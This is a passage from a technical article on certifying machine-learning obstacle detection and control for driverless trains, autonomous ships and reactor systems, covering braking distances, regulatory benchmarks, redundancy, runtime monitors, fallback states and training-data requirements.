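| Person or passenger car, at night | under 60 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target, 1.88 m high | 323 m (mean), range 147 to 600 m | Russian field experiments |
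| Child-sized target, 1.28 m high | 186 m (mean), range 106 to 320 m | Russian field experiments |
| Tree, at 50 to 70 km/h | 60 m (median), range 50 to 130 m | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock, at 20 to 120 km/h | 30 m (median), range 7 to 100 m | Japanese accident statistics |

The Japanese distances are much shorter, perhaps partly because accident statistics leave out the obstacles that drivers saw early enough to avoid. Detection distance also depends heavily on contrast. In another set of German experiments, drivers detected a 0.4 m² rectangle from more than 750 m when its contrast with the background was 30 per cent, but from only 240 m at 8 per cent.

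A rough calculation shows what these distances mean for a moving train. Suppose the driver reacts in two seconds and the train then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs

2v + v²/2 metres

to stop. At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, this comes to 240 m, so by day the driver can just stop for a person without a safety jacket. A faster train would hit them. With only 60 m of warning at night, the limit is about 33 km/h. The depot train from the railway example needs 84 m at its top speed of 40 km/h, so its driver would normally be able to stop for a person by day but not at night.

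Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre attached to Germany's Federal Railway Authority, also published 711 new measurements from two train simulators. The 43 qualified drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes measured 90 or 180 cm and were the orange of a German safety jacket or a duller brown. They appeared about 800 m ahead on straight track, and the simulators recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance.

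Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, analysed reaction times from the same experiments. Size had the largest effect. Drivers took more than four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest on screen as to those that looked largest. They took 25 per cent longer when contrast was low. They also reacted more slowly at low speed, perhaps because a distant cube then grows more slowly in their view. The longest average reaction time was 15.7 seconds, for a small brown cube at 40 km/h, while the longest average at 160 km/h was 4.8 seconds.

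The slower reaction is less dangerous. At 40 km/h, the train covers about 175 m in 15.7 seconds and still has 625 m left, far more than it needs to stop. At 160 km/h, it covers about 210 m in 4.8 seconds and has 590 m left, but it needs almost 990 m to stop with the braking assumed above. Even a driver who reacted instantly at 800 m would hit the obstacle. A detector that reacts faster than a person therefore does not necessarily prevent more collisions, because at high speed it also needs to detect obstacles from further away.

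Cogan and colleagues give several reasons why drivers might react more slowly in service. The participants expected cubes to appear and did not have to decide whether each one was dangerous, and their sessions were much shorter than a seven-hour shift. On the other hand, drivers who know a route can anticipate where obstacles are likely. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed, which is a more serious gap for setting a target. The experiments therefore provide reaction times for the cubes drivers saw, but no probability of failure on demand.

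### The legal case for using the driver as a reference

European rail law allows three ways to accept a risk. One of them, comparison with a reference system, could spare a developer much of the calculation described above. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the driver qualifies as such a system. The regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, so a developer doesn't have to reproduce everything a driver can do. The developer can split the driver's work into functions, such as detecting an object and judging whether it is an obstacle, and compare the machine with a person on each.

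The driver and the machine issue similar commands to the train, and Tagiew and Balaji cite a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A camera-based system would then need only a fairly simple comparison of performance for each function. A system that relies on inputs humans lack, such as radar, would need another reference system or principle to demonstrate at least the same level of safety. Tagiew and Balaji stress that their article is not an official position of the authority.

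The argument seems reasonable for the interfaces, but the network and the driver can make quite different mistakes even when the camera and the eye receive similar light. A driver who recognises people in orange jackets will also recognise them in grey ones, but a network might not. An average score does not show that difference, so the comparison would have to cover individual types of obstacle. Moreover, the acceptable safety record belongs to a whole railway, with fences, level crossings and a driver, so a low collision rate is weak evidence of how well the driver sees.

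DIN SPEC 91516, published in July 2025 by the German standards body DIN (2025), provides a framework for such comparisons. It covers three groups of measures: failure per demand or per hour, reaction time and distance, and the share of accidents avoided. Developers can obtain the figures from human reliability analysis (a theoretical estimate of error rates), simulators, field experiments or accident statistics. DIN says the document is meant to define terms, metrics and measurement methods and to provide sample measurements. An applicant can use it to measure drivers and machines in the same way, but the applicant and the assessor would still have to agree on a pass mark. Tagiew and Balaji hope their data will help turn the document into a full standard.

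### How many collisions drivers actually avoid

Accident records are an incomplete basis for a pass mark because railways record collisions far more reliably than near misses. If a driver sees a fallen tree and stops, the event may never enter a database. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, found an indirect way to estimate the number of near misses. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so every obstacle in those conditions leads to a recorded collision, and these collisions give the frequency of obstacles. They also assumed that obstacles are equally frequent in good visibility, so any shortfall in collisions there must represent collisions that drivers prevented.

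The data came from a regional network in Europe and covered about two years. Of 921 accidents, 611 had usable locations. Trains spent 41.55 per cent of their running in good visibility, meaning on straight track by day, but only 33.72 per cent of accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 0.284,

or about 28 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 40 per cent. Since drivers avoid no collisions in the remaining conditions, by assumption, the overall figure is 0.284 × 0.4155, or about 12 per cent.

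The assumptions could push the estimate in either direction. If drivers avoided 10 per cent of collisions at night and in curves, the figure for good visibility would rise to about 36 per cent. But collisions with wild animals are among the most common accidents in the data, and if animals are on the track more often at night, the method mistakes a difference in animal behaviour for collisions avoided by drivers. Lahneche and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions need validation, and that they ignored train speed and differences between curves. Four of the six work at Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a modest benchmark. Even so, the result fits the braking calculation, which shows that a driver can often see an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time.

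This also explains most of the gap between an error every 1,000 hours and a failure to avoid 72 per cent of collisions. The first figure is a rate of driver mistakes, whereas the second covers collisions, including those in which the driver made no mistake.

### Is matching the driver enough?

Suppose the drivers on the example line avoid 12 per cent of collisions. With ten dangerous obstacles a year, about nine end in a collision. A detector that works better in the dark might cut this to five. An authority that accepted no more than one collision in ten years, whatever the cause, would reject the detector because five a year is 50 times that limit, and the line would go on having nine a year. Lahneche and colleagues argue for reasonable expectations for this reason.

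There are also substantial arguments against a low pass mark. Drivers do more than prevent collisions outright. Late braking can make a collision less severe, as Lahneche and colleagues point out, and a horn can give people time to get off the track. A machine could match the 12 per cent and do none of this. Its errors could also fall mostly on one group, such as children, and every train running the same frozen model would repeat them. If a driverless train is rejected, the operator could still use its detector to warn a driver on board, which would bring much of the safety benefit but not the savings in staff.

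The average is also the wrong reference for many uses, because it comes from a network whose trains often run too fast to stop within the distance a driver can see. The depot train runs at no more than 40 km/h, so it can stop for almost anyone its driver sees by day. A detector that avoided only 28 per cent of collisions there would be far worse than the driver it replaced.

A better target would separate the detector's performance from the train's ability to brake. For each speed, type of obstacle and level of visibility, the operator could require the system to detect obstacles at least as early as an attentive driver would. It could then set a probability of failure on demand, such as safe.trAIn's 1 per cent, for obstacles within that range. Lahneche and colleagues similarly call for high-integrity detection at a range at least as good as a person's. The remaining collisions would be a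 reason to lower the speed limit or build a fence rather than retrain the network.

### What "expected of a conventional ship" means

The MASS Code's benchmark, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", is not quantified and is ambiguous. "Expected" could mean the safety record that conventional ships actually achieve, or the safety they would achieve if every crew followed the rules and kept a proper lookout. The second standard is stricter, because some accidents happen because nobody was keeping a lookout.

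It is also unclear whose safety counts. The chapter on risk assessment lists risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself, but does not explicitly mention people on other vessels. By that measure, removing the crew from a container ship makes it safer because nobody on board can be harmed, even if the ship hits more fishing boats. IMO is unlikely to intend this, because another of its stated objectives is that ships should coexist safely without negatively affecting one another. A careful submitter would therefore compare the risk to other vessels separately.

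The submitter needs accident and traffic data to turn the benchmark into a target. Suppose conventional ships of the same type hit a small boat once in 500 ship-years, and each ship meets 200 small boats a year on a possible collision course. That is one collision in 100,000 encounters. To match that rate, the network could miss one boat in 100 if the radar and the officer ashore caught 999 of every 1,000 boats it missed, but only one in 1,000 if they caught 99 of every 100. These figures are invented. Real ones would be open to negotiation, so two administrations could apply the same sentence of the Code and reach targets that differ by a factor of ten or more.

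### Figures for nuclear protection systems

For protection functions, nuclear engineers normally aim for a probability of failure on demand much lower than safe.trAIn's 1 per cent. Standards and regulators also limit what a plant may claim, however good its evidence looks. IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about 1 in 10,000 for a single system that relies on software. In its general safety principles, ONR allows claims down to about 1 in 100,000 for the simultaneous failure of identical channels in a simple system. It expects a weaker claim if the system is complex or novel, and a neural network is usually both.

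Suppose the water in a steam generator falls dangerously low once in ten years, and a failure to shut down in that situation is tolerable once in a million years. The protection then needs a probability of failure on demand no higher than 1 in 100,000. One software-based system at the limit of 1 in 10,000 is not enough, so the designers add a second system of a different kind. If the two fail independently, the second can fail as often as once in ten demands.

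Even a modest target of one in ten would be hard to demonstrate for a learned component, because its reliability in real emergencies is difficult to measure. The plant's operator would also have to show that the same emergency would not cause both systems to fail.

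## Placing the learned component in the system

A network that misses too many obstacles may still be acceptable if the rest of the system relies on it less. The developer can use its output to advise a person, put a conventional program between it and the machinery, or add a second detector that works differently. These designs require more money or staff, or reduce performance, and they help only if a person or another part of the system can make up for the network's errors.

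### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the cross-industry report on AI and functional safety, contains a scheme for sorting such designs. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. The scheme first assigns each use of AI a level, according to how it can affect a safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
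| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that detects people and stops the depot train |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic aid inside a protection system |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that makes automated decisions | A model that drafts code for an emergency brake |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that doesn't | A model that drafts code for a diagnostic display |
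| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network that adjusts a steam generator's water valve, backed by a conventional reactor trip |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Passenger information software with no link to the brakes |

The valve network belongs at level C because poor control would trigger the reactor trip more often. If valve control were itself classified as a safety function, the network would move to A1.

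The scheme also has three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II on their own, but they suffice when combined with additional requirements and methods. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A single product can span several classes. For example, the code that multiplies a network's weights is ordinary software in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

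At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs a tailored set of requirements, and the committee knew of no adequate set for Class III. At level D, existing methods of reducing risk are enough for every class. A developer who can't get a network out of Class III could still use it at level D, but a conventional system would have to perform the whole safety function. Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning in service.

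The boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether somebody can find convincing methods, so two assessors could classify the same obstacle detector differently. The document is also a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, and its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will offer guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

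### Advice only

The depot train could keep its driver and use the network only to give warnings. Suppose the driver misses 5 per cent of obstacles, the network misses 10 per cent, and the driver brakes at every warning. The train then fails to brake only if both miss the obstacle. If the driver stays as alert as before and the misses are independent, this happens for 0.5 per cent of obstacles (0.05 × 0.1).

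However, drivers may watch less carefully once they trust the warnings. If the driver then misses 30 per cent of the obstacles that the network doesn't report, the two together miss 3 per cent of all obstacles, still fewer than the driver alone would miss. If the driver misses more than 50 per cent of those unreported obstacles, the combination is worse than having no network. The operator therefore needs to test drivers with the warning system, because tests of the network alone can't measure this effect.

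The main drawback of using the learned component to advise a driver is that the railway still has to pay the driver. Advice is also less suited to fast decisions, because a driver may have only a few seconds to check a warning.

### A conventional limiter

If the network issues commands, a conventional program can keep them within safe bounds. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives "safety cage" as a name for this design, and EN 50716 lists a related technique, the safety bag.

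The bounds have to allow for the time a system takes to respond. Suppose the water in a steam generator must stay above 20 per cent. If the network wrongly closes the valve, the level falls by 0.5 percentage points a second, and a conventional controller needs 10 seconds to restore the flow. A limiter that steps in at 20 per cent is too late, because the level drops to 15 per cent before it recovers. The right threshold is

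lowest safe level + rate of fall × recovery time = 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per cent.

With a recovery time of 60 seconds, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If that were also the normal operating level, the conventional controller would be in control most of the time and the network would add almost nothing. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns of this problem, in which a learned component under very tight limits merely imitates its limiter.

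For more complex plants, engineers can use barrier functions, a method from control theory, to calculate a region of states from which the conventional controller can always keep the plant safe. The system switches to that controller when the plant approaches the edge of the region. The calculated region tends to be smaller than necessary, so the system sometimes switches when the network could safely have stayed in control.

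A limiter also works well for a network that saves energy by choosing how hard a train accelerates, since train protection already enforces the speed limit. It works much less well for an obstacle detector, because it can't distinguish a correct "clear track" message from a deadly one sent when somebody is standing on the line. It can still reduce the consequences of an error. With the braking assumed earlier, lowering the depot train's top speed from 40 to 20 km/h shortens its stopping distance from 84 m to about 27 m, though every trip from the depot takes longer.

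### No simple checker can find a person on the track

A conventional checker is attractive when checking an answer is easier than producing it. An operator can compare the steam generator network's estimate with the reading on an ordinary water gauge. But to check that no person is on the track, a program must be able to find people, and if engineers could write a simple program that did this reliably, they wouldn't need the network.

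Simpler programs can still catch some failures. They can notice that the camera has stopped sending new images, that the lens is dirty, or that the rails are not where the map places them. A runtime monitor can also look for signs that the network is outside its competence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes monitors that examine the input, the output or the activity inside the network, and each has a weakness:

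- Simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input is as complex as an image.
- A check on the output needs a known boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.
- A network's own confidence can be high when it is wrong. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that classifiers often fail silently in this way.

A developer can train a second network to predict when the first will fail, but then has to show that the two don't make the same mistakes. For example, both networks may confuse a person half covered by snow with ordinary snow.

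False alarms limit monitors too. Suppose a monitor flags 80 per cent of the images in which the network misses an obstacle and 1 per cent of all other images. It would cut the network's undetected misses from 10 to 2 per cent of obstacles. But with a camera that takes ten images a second, it would also raise a false flag about every ten seconds on an empty line. The train would have to wait for several flags in a row before reacting, which leaves less distance for braking.

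On the container ship, radar can serve as a partial checker for the network. It detects large steel ships well, but small wooden boats return weak echoes. The network may also be weakest at detecting these boats, so both could miss the same boat.

### The case for certifying some driverless trains

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska argued that authorities could certify driverless freight trains, metros and trams on open track if machine learning were used only for perception. In their design, perception includes detecting obstacles, reading trackside signals where the train doesn't receive them electronically, recognising landmarks to determine the train's position, and detecting passengers near the doors.

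A conventional program, which Haxthausen and colleagues call the kernel, supervises speed and decides when to brake. Engineers can specify all its behaviour in advance and certify it under the existing railway standards. For perception, the researchers use UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Its examples come mostly from road vehicles.

Each image-based perception function has two channels, one learned and one using hand-written image processing. A conventional voter compares them:

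- If both channels report an obstacle at different distances, the voter passes on the shorter distance.
- If they disagree about whether there is an obstacle for longer than a set period, the voter reports a fault and the train makes an emergency stop.
- If either channel detects passengers near the doors, the train stays in the station. Here the conventional channel can be a simple light curtain, which needs no image processing.

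The argument for this design is that the two channels use different methods. Haxthausen and colleagues therefore treat the channels' failures as independent and multiply the probabilities. A learned function is then never a single point of failure, and the developer needs less data to justify it, which helps because railway image collections are much smaller than those for cars. They judged that a system using only learned perception could not be certified at the time. They also excluded high-speed trains, because experimental evidence for obstacle detection stopped at 120 km/h.

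The strongest part of the proposal is its conventional kernel, which confines the new assurance problem to a few functions and lets an assessor judge the rest by familiar methods. The case for the perception functions is weaker. Haxthausen and colleagues assume that both channels are free of systematic errors, but a frozen network's misses fit the European definition of a systematic failure. The proposal therefore assumes much of what the developer has to prove, and it leaves the numerical calculation of the remaining risk for later work.

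Another difficulty is that the conventional channel may perform poorly. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) compared learned and conventional methods on a related but easier problem, detecting that a train has run over something. They rolled a freight wagon over 60 objects, including bones, roof tiles, wood and steel, at 5 to 15 km/h. A neural network using accelerometers on the wagon distinguished these events from normal running with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent, while two methods based on fixed thresholds reached 85.3 and 88.6 per cent. With the best sensor positions the gap was much smaller, with the network reaching 100 per cent and the threshold methods 92.3 and 97.2 per cent.

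This was a small, slow trial, and none of the three methods used camera images, so the figures don't apply to obstacle detection. Hand-written rules probably do even worse at finding people in images, since developers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write. If the conventional channel missed half of all obstacles, it would at best halve the network's misses, and each of its persistent false alarms could still stop the train.

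A short waiting period in the voter causes more unnecessary stops, but a long one may leave too little distance to brake, since a train at 120 km/h covers 100 m every three seconds. Haxthausen and colleagues do not specify how long the period should be.

### How shared causes weaken redundancy

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). That rate would just meet safe.trAIn's target.

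Now suppose a fifth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as fog. Then 2 per cent of obstacles defeat both detectors for that reason. Each detector misses another 8 per cent independently, so

both miss = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.0264,

or about 2.6 per cent. The pair is still much better than one detector, but it misses more than two and a half times as many obstacles as the independent calculation predicts. A third detector with the same shared cause only brings the figure down to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1 per cent. However many detectors the developer adds, the figure stays above 2 per cent until somebody deals with the fog.

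The developer can make shared causes of failure less likely by varying how the detectors are made. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests different teams, labelling rules, training data, computing hardware, sensors and types of AI. Different sensors are probably the most valuable for obstacle detection, because even very different networks trained by separate teams will miss a person in a camera image that is completely white with fog.

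The technical report also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Simulation can reveal such causes only under the conditions its builders thought to include. A more direct check is to show both detectors the same 1,000 real obstacles. If each misses 100 and the misses are independent, both should miss about ten of the same obstacles. If both miss the same 26, the developer should look for what those obstacles have in common.

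The voting rule also affects the result. The table below assumes that each detector misses 10 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of situations where the track is clear. It also assumes that false alarms are independent and that a shared cause affects all the detectors.

| The train brakes if | Missed, independent | Missed, a fifth shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
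| The only detector reports an obstacle | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 1% | 2.6% | 2% |
| Both of two do | 19% | 17% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 2.8% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Any of three does | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |

Protection systems often use two-out-of-three voting because one faulty channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. With these detectors, however, two-out-of-three voting misses more obstacles than a pair in which either detector can stop the train. A railway whose priority is to avoid missing people would choose the pair and accept more unnecessary stops. Extra detectors also need maintenance and testing. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) warns that AI makes a system more complex overall, which can weaken its integrity, especially when engineers later have to modify it.

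### Fallback states on rails, at sea and in a reactor

All these designs need a safe state to enter when a check fails. For a train this is usually a standstill. In the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, a loss of obstacle detection causes an emergency stop, while an uncertain position only slows the train down. If a fault is permanent, a person has to drive the train remotely or climb aboard. The train can't return to autonomous operation until somebody resets the controller. Standing still is not always safe even for a train, for example in a smoke-filled tunnel or across a level crossing.

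A ship needs more than one fallback option because the right one depends on where it is. If it loses power one nautical mile from rocks and drifts towards them at 2 knots, it will reach them in half an hour. It could drop anchor in shallow water, but not in the deep ocean, where it might slow down and hold its heading. The MASS Code therefore allows for several fallback states and, depending on the risk assessment, calls for more than one independent state to be available at any time. IMO also calls for anchoring gear that works remotely or autonomously in a fallback state, and for machinery that can support the fallback states when the connection to shore fails. If the ship can't stay within any fallback state, a contingency plan applies.

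The Code doesn't require a fallback for every fault. If low sun makes the container ship's camera unusable, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue as long as it can operate within its overall limits, perhaps with a person on lookout. This avoids unnecessary manoeuvres, but it depends on the ship detecting that the camera is unusable.

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but an hour later the fuel still produces heat at roughly 1 per cent of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 30 megawatts, which water has to carry away. Switching off a faulty learned valve controller is therefore not enough to make the plant safe, because the steam generator may still need water. The plant needs a conventional controller or another source of cooling that keeps working after the learned controller is disconnected.

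A fallback state is useful only if something triggers it. If neither the network nor any other channel detects a person, nothing triggers the train to stop.

### The person as a safety layer

Designers often rely on a person to catch problems that the machines do not detect. The MASS Code calls for an override, which should be simple to use and independent of the system it controls. Independence is sensible because a stop button that runs through the navigation software might fail when that software does.

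When control moves between the ship and the shore, or between two control centres, only one place may have control at a time, both ends must be able to see which one, and the ship must never be without control. IMO also wants the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure.

These rules cover equipment and procedures, but the Code gives no figures for how quickly or reliably people take over, so an applicant would have to measure this in its own control centre. The German simulator experiments offer a rough comparison for reacting, the first part of the task. Train drivers in them sometimes took more than 15 seconds to react to an obstacle, even though they were already in control and expected one. A remote operator who has been watching a screen with little happening on it would also have to understand the situation and take control.

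The time a remote operator has to intervene varies widely. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 370 m a minute. If radar picks up a stationary ship six nautical miles ahead, the officer ashore has half an hour, which should be enough. If a wooden boat becomes visible only at 800 m, the officer has just over two minutes to notice it, take over and turn the ship. On the depot train, a remote operator who took ten seconds to brake would need 173 m to stop instead of 84 m. Remote operators are therefore much better suited to deciding whether a stopped train may continue than to saving a person on the track.

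A human supervisor can also fail for the same reason as the network. An officer ashore who watches the same camera feed will miss the same boat in fog, and a storm that blurs the picture may also disrupt the satellite link. Radar or a lookout on board would give the officer a more independent view.

Finally, one person may supervise several ships, and much of the saving in staff would come from this. Suppose each ship needs the officer's full attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With two ships, there is a 5 per cent chance that the officer is already busy when one of them needs help. With ten ships, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. The Code includes an example of this problem, in which a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second and the assumptions behind the approval may need another review.

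## Defining the operating conditions and collecting the data

The operational design domain (ODD) is a developer's statement of the conditions in which a network has to work. It partly replaces a full specification, which nobody can write because it would have to give the correct output for every image a camera might take. The ODD can include conditions that must hold, such as daylight, and conditions that must be absent, such as floodwater over the rails.

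Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give a small example from a factory, where a network checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts set limits on brightness and allowed the part to be up to 30 degrees off its usual angle and up to 5 millimetres out of position. Anyone can check whether a photograph meets these limits. An obstacle detector needs many more limits, and some conditions, such as what people near the track are wearing, have no natural scale.

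The operational design domain (ODD) defines which inputs the network must handle, but not the correct output for each. Labelled examples provide those outputs, so a gap in the data leaves the specification incomplete.

### The ship's envelope and the network's domain

IMO's MASS Code separates the limits of the whole ship from those of each function. The operational envelope describes what the ship can and cannot do, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and how people and machines divide the work. An ODD is the range in which a single system can operate as intended, and the envelope includes the ODDs of all relevant systems. For the container ship with the vessel-detecting network, the two might look like this (the figures are invented):

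| Condition | Ship's operational envelope | Network's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day and night, with a lookout on the bridge at night | Daylight |
| Visibility | At least 0.5 nautical miles | At least 2 nautical miles |
| Wave height | Up to 4 m | Up to 2.5 m |
| Equipment | At least one radar working | Both cameras working, lenses clean |

At sunset, the network leaves its ODD but the ship stays within its envelope, so the ship is in the degraded state described earlier and needs no fallback state. The last row is in the table because the Code counts internal events, such as component failure, as part of an ODD. The submitter must base each ODD on a risk assessment and document the foreseeable malfunctions, the role of people and what must be in place before anyone switches the function on.

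Under the Code, an autonomous system should also detect whether it is inside its ODD. This is easy for daylight and fairly easy for wave height. Visibility is harder, because fog can lie in patches and a sensor on the mast measures only the air around it. A limit such as "no unusual types of vessel" would be nearly useless, since the system would have to recognise an unusual vessel to detect that it had left its ODD. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a method called PROWL that is designed to flag objects from outside the ODD without labelled examples of them, but a submitter would need evidence of how many such objects it misses.

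It therefore seems sensible to define the ODD mainly by conditions the ship can measure. The developer then has to make sure the data cover everything the ship might meet within those limits, including wooden canoes.

### Dividing the domain into small pieces

An ODD for a mainline train covers so many situations that a single test score for all of them means little. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) introduced micro-ODDs, the small sub-domains that Thomas and Conrad recommend for the railway. They break the acceptable risk down into a performance target for each network in the perception system. They then divide the possible inputs into micro-ODDs and test the riskier micro-ODDs more, because testing everything is not feasible. For the depot train, a person on the track at dusk would get far more tests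 than a branch on the track at noon.

The reason full coverage is out of reach is multiplication. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, a Deutsche Bahn paper on automated train inspection, give the number of combinations as the product of the number of values each condition can take. With 6 kinds of weather, 4 of light, 5 of track layout and 12 of obstacle, that is

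6 × 4 × 5 × 12 = 1,440 combinations.

Adding 5 distance bands and 3 levels of contrast brings the total to 21,600 combinations. At 100 images for each, the developer would need more than 2 million images, many of them showing rare situations.

Walter and Hegemann suggest reducing the number of combinations by pairwise testing, in which every pair of values must occur together at least once. The minimum is then 12 × 6 = 72 combinations, the product of the lengths of the two longest lists. They cite case studies in which many failures came from one characteristic or a combination of two, but those studies were of conventional software. A network might detect a person in a dark coat, a person at dusk and a person in the rain, yet miss a person in a dark coat at dusk in the rain.

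In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) defined a narrow domain consisting of one movement of a shunting locomotive in a Munich freight yard, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four sub-domains, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complicated. They represented obstacles as cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres instead of listing possible objects, reasoning that the locomotive has to stop whatever the object is.

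In 56 simulated runs, the system generally recognised cubes smaller than 2 metres but had trouble with larger ones because of how it grouped laser measurements into objects. It also braked for cubes beside the track on curves, where its digital map was too coarse. Tests with only small obstacles on straight track would have revealed neither fault. However, the detector was a conventional program that used laser data. Cubes are less useful for a neural network that uses camera images, because it has to learn what people look like.

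### How far away the people in the images must be

Braking turns a speed limit into a requirement for the data. A train at speed v with a delay of t seconds and a deceleration of a needs

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, with a 2-second delay and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², this is 56 + 482 metres, or about 540 m. The training data therefore have to contain people at 540 m, as well as at every shorter distance, since someone can step onto the track late.

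People at that distance look tiny in camera images. In an image 4,112 pixels wide, from a camera with a 40-degree field of view, an adult 1.7 m tall is about 18 pixels high at 540 m, compared with about 190 pixels at 50 m. In a full-HD image, the adult at 540 m is only 8 pixels high. A network trained mostly on people standing on platforms has had very few training examples like this. The same problem is probably one reason why, in the British test described earlier, a detector trained on a public data set found no signals at 400 m.

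*OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance of rail vehicles at about five times that of road vehicles and recommends high-resolution cameras with a narrow field of view. Halving the field of view to 20 degrees would roughly double the distant person's height in the image, to 37 pixels. The train would need several cameras pointing in different directions, because on a curve the track soon leaves a narrow field of view.

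The requirement also depends on the condition of the rails. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 100 km/h grows to about 830 m, so the developer has to use the worst braking that the ODD allows. If the data show people only up to 240 m away, the same calculation with the original braking figures gives a speed limit of about 65 km/h. A developer who can't collect images of people farther away can still have a usable system by including that speed limit in the ODD.

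The images collected for a ship have to show obstacles as far away as the ship travels in the time it needs to react and turn. If the container ship is moving at 12 knots and needs four minutes to avoid a boat, the images have to show small boats about 1.5 km away.

### Judging the data

To judge whether a data set is representative, it is more useful to check that each sub-domain has enough different examples than to check that conditions are as common in the data as in service. A data set that matched a railway exactly would contain almost nobody on the track, so developers deliberately include more of the rare and dangerous cases.

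A dataset can contain far fewer distinct examples than images or labels, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and one person in view of several sensors gets a label in each. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 7 million labels from 88 minutes of recordings in Hamburg and Berlin, but only 225 of them mark wheelchairs. A single wheelchair in view of five sensors, at ten frames a second, would produce 225 labels in 4.5 seconds.

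Labels can also be wrong. Walter and Hegemann want qualified staff to label images by a written guide, with an "uncertain" option so that they don't have to guess. They suggest measuring agreement between labellers with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. Take two people who each mark 100 of 1,000 images as showing a person, but choose the same image only 70 times. They agree on 94 per cent of all images, and chance alone would give 82 per cent, so

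kappa = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

Each labeller disputes 30 per cent of the people the other found, even though their overall agreement is 94 per cent. The kappa figure makes this disagreement easier to notice. A clearer guide or better training for the labellers may reduce it.

Specialists first labelled objects in the laser data from the Hamburg and Berlin recordings. Software then projected the labels onto the camera, infrared and radar images, and people checked and corrected them. Finally, the track operator DB InfraGO reviewed a random sample of about 5 per cent of the data. Such a review can be used to estimate the error rate, but it can't remove most of the errors. If 1 per cent of 7 million labels were wrong, the sample would contain only about 3,500 of the 70,000 mistakes.

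Missing labels are especially harmful because training penalises the network for detecting people the labeller overlooked. For this reason, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) left the pedestrian data set RAWPED out of their comparison in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. RAWPED has more than 22,000 labelled images, but the labels are incomplete in all 135 scenes.

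The last check is that the test data are new to the network. If frames from one video end up in both the training and test data, the network can score well by memorising the scene. Splitting the data by recording is better but may not be enough, because different recordings can show the same place. Tagiew and colleagues suggest a split for OSDaR23 that puts two recordings from Hamburg's Altona station in the training set and a third in the test set, so the training and test images may share a background. Bätz and colleagues split their images by location, which is a stricter test of whether the network can recognise people without relying on a familiar background.

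### Public data sets

Developers of road vehicles have far more public data, but it transfers poorly to railways. Road data sets seldom include fallen trees or rocks (*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research*, 2025). Even people look different enough when viewed from a train to affect detection. When Bätz and colleagues took a detector trained on general photographs and trained it further on 1,500 railway images, its average precision for people rose from 54.5 to 71.2. This score, out of 100, reflects both missed objects and false detections.

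These are some of the main railway collections:

| Data set | Size | Content and limits |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (2019) | 8,500 images | Scenes from 38 countries, but few labelled objects in each |
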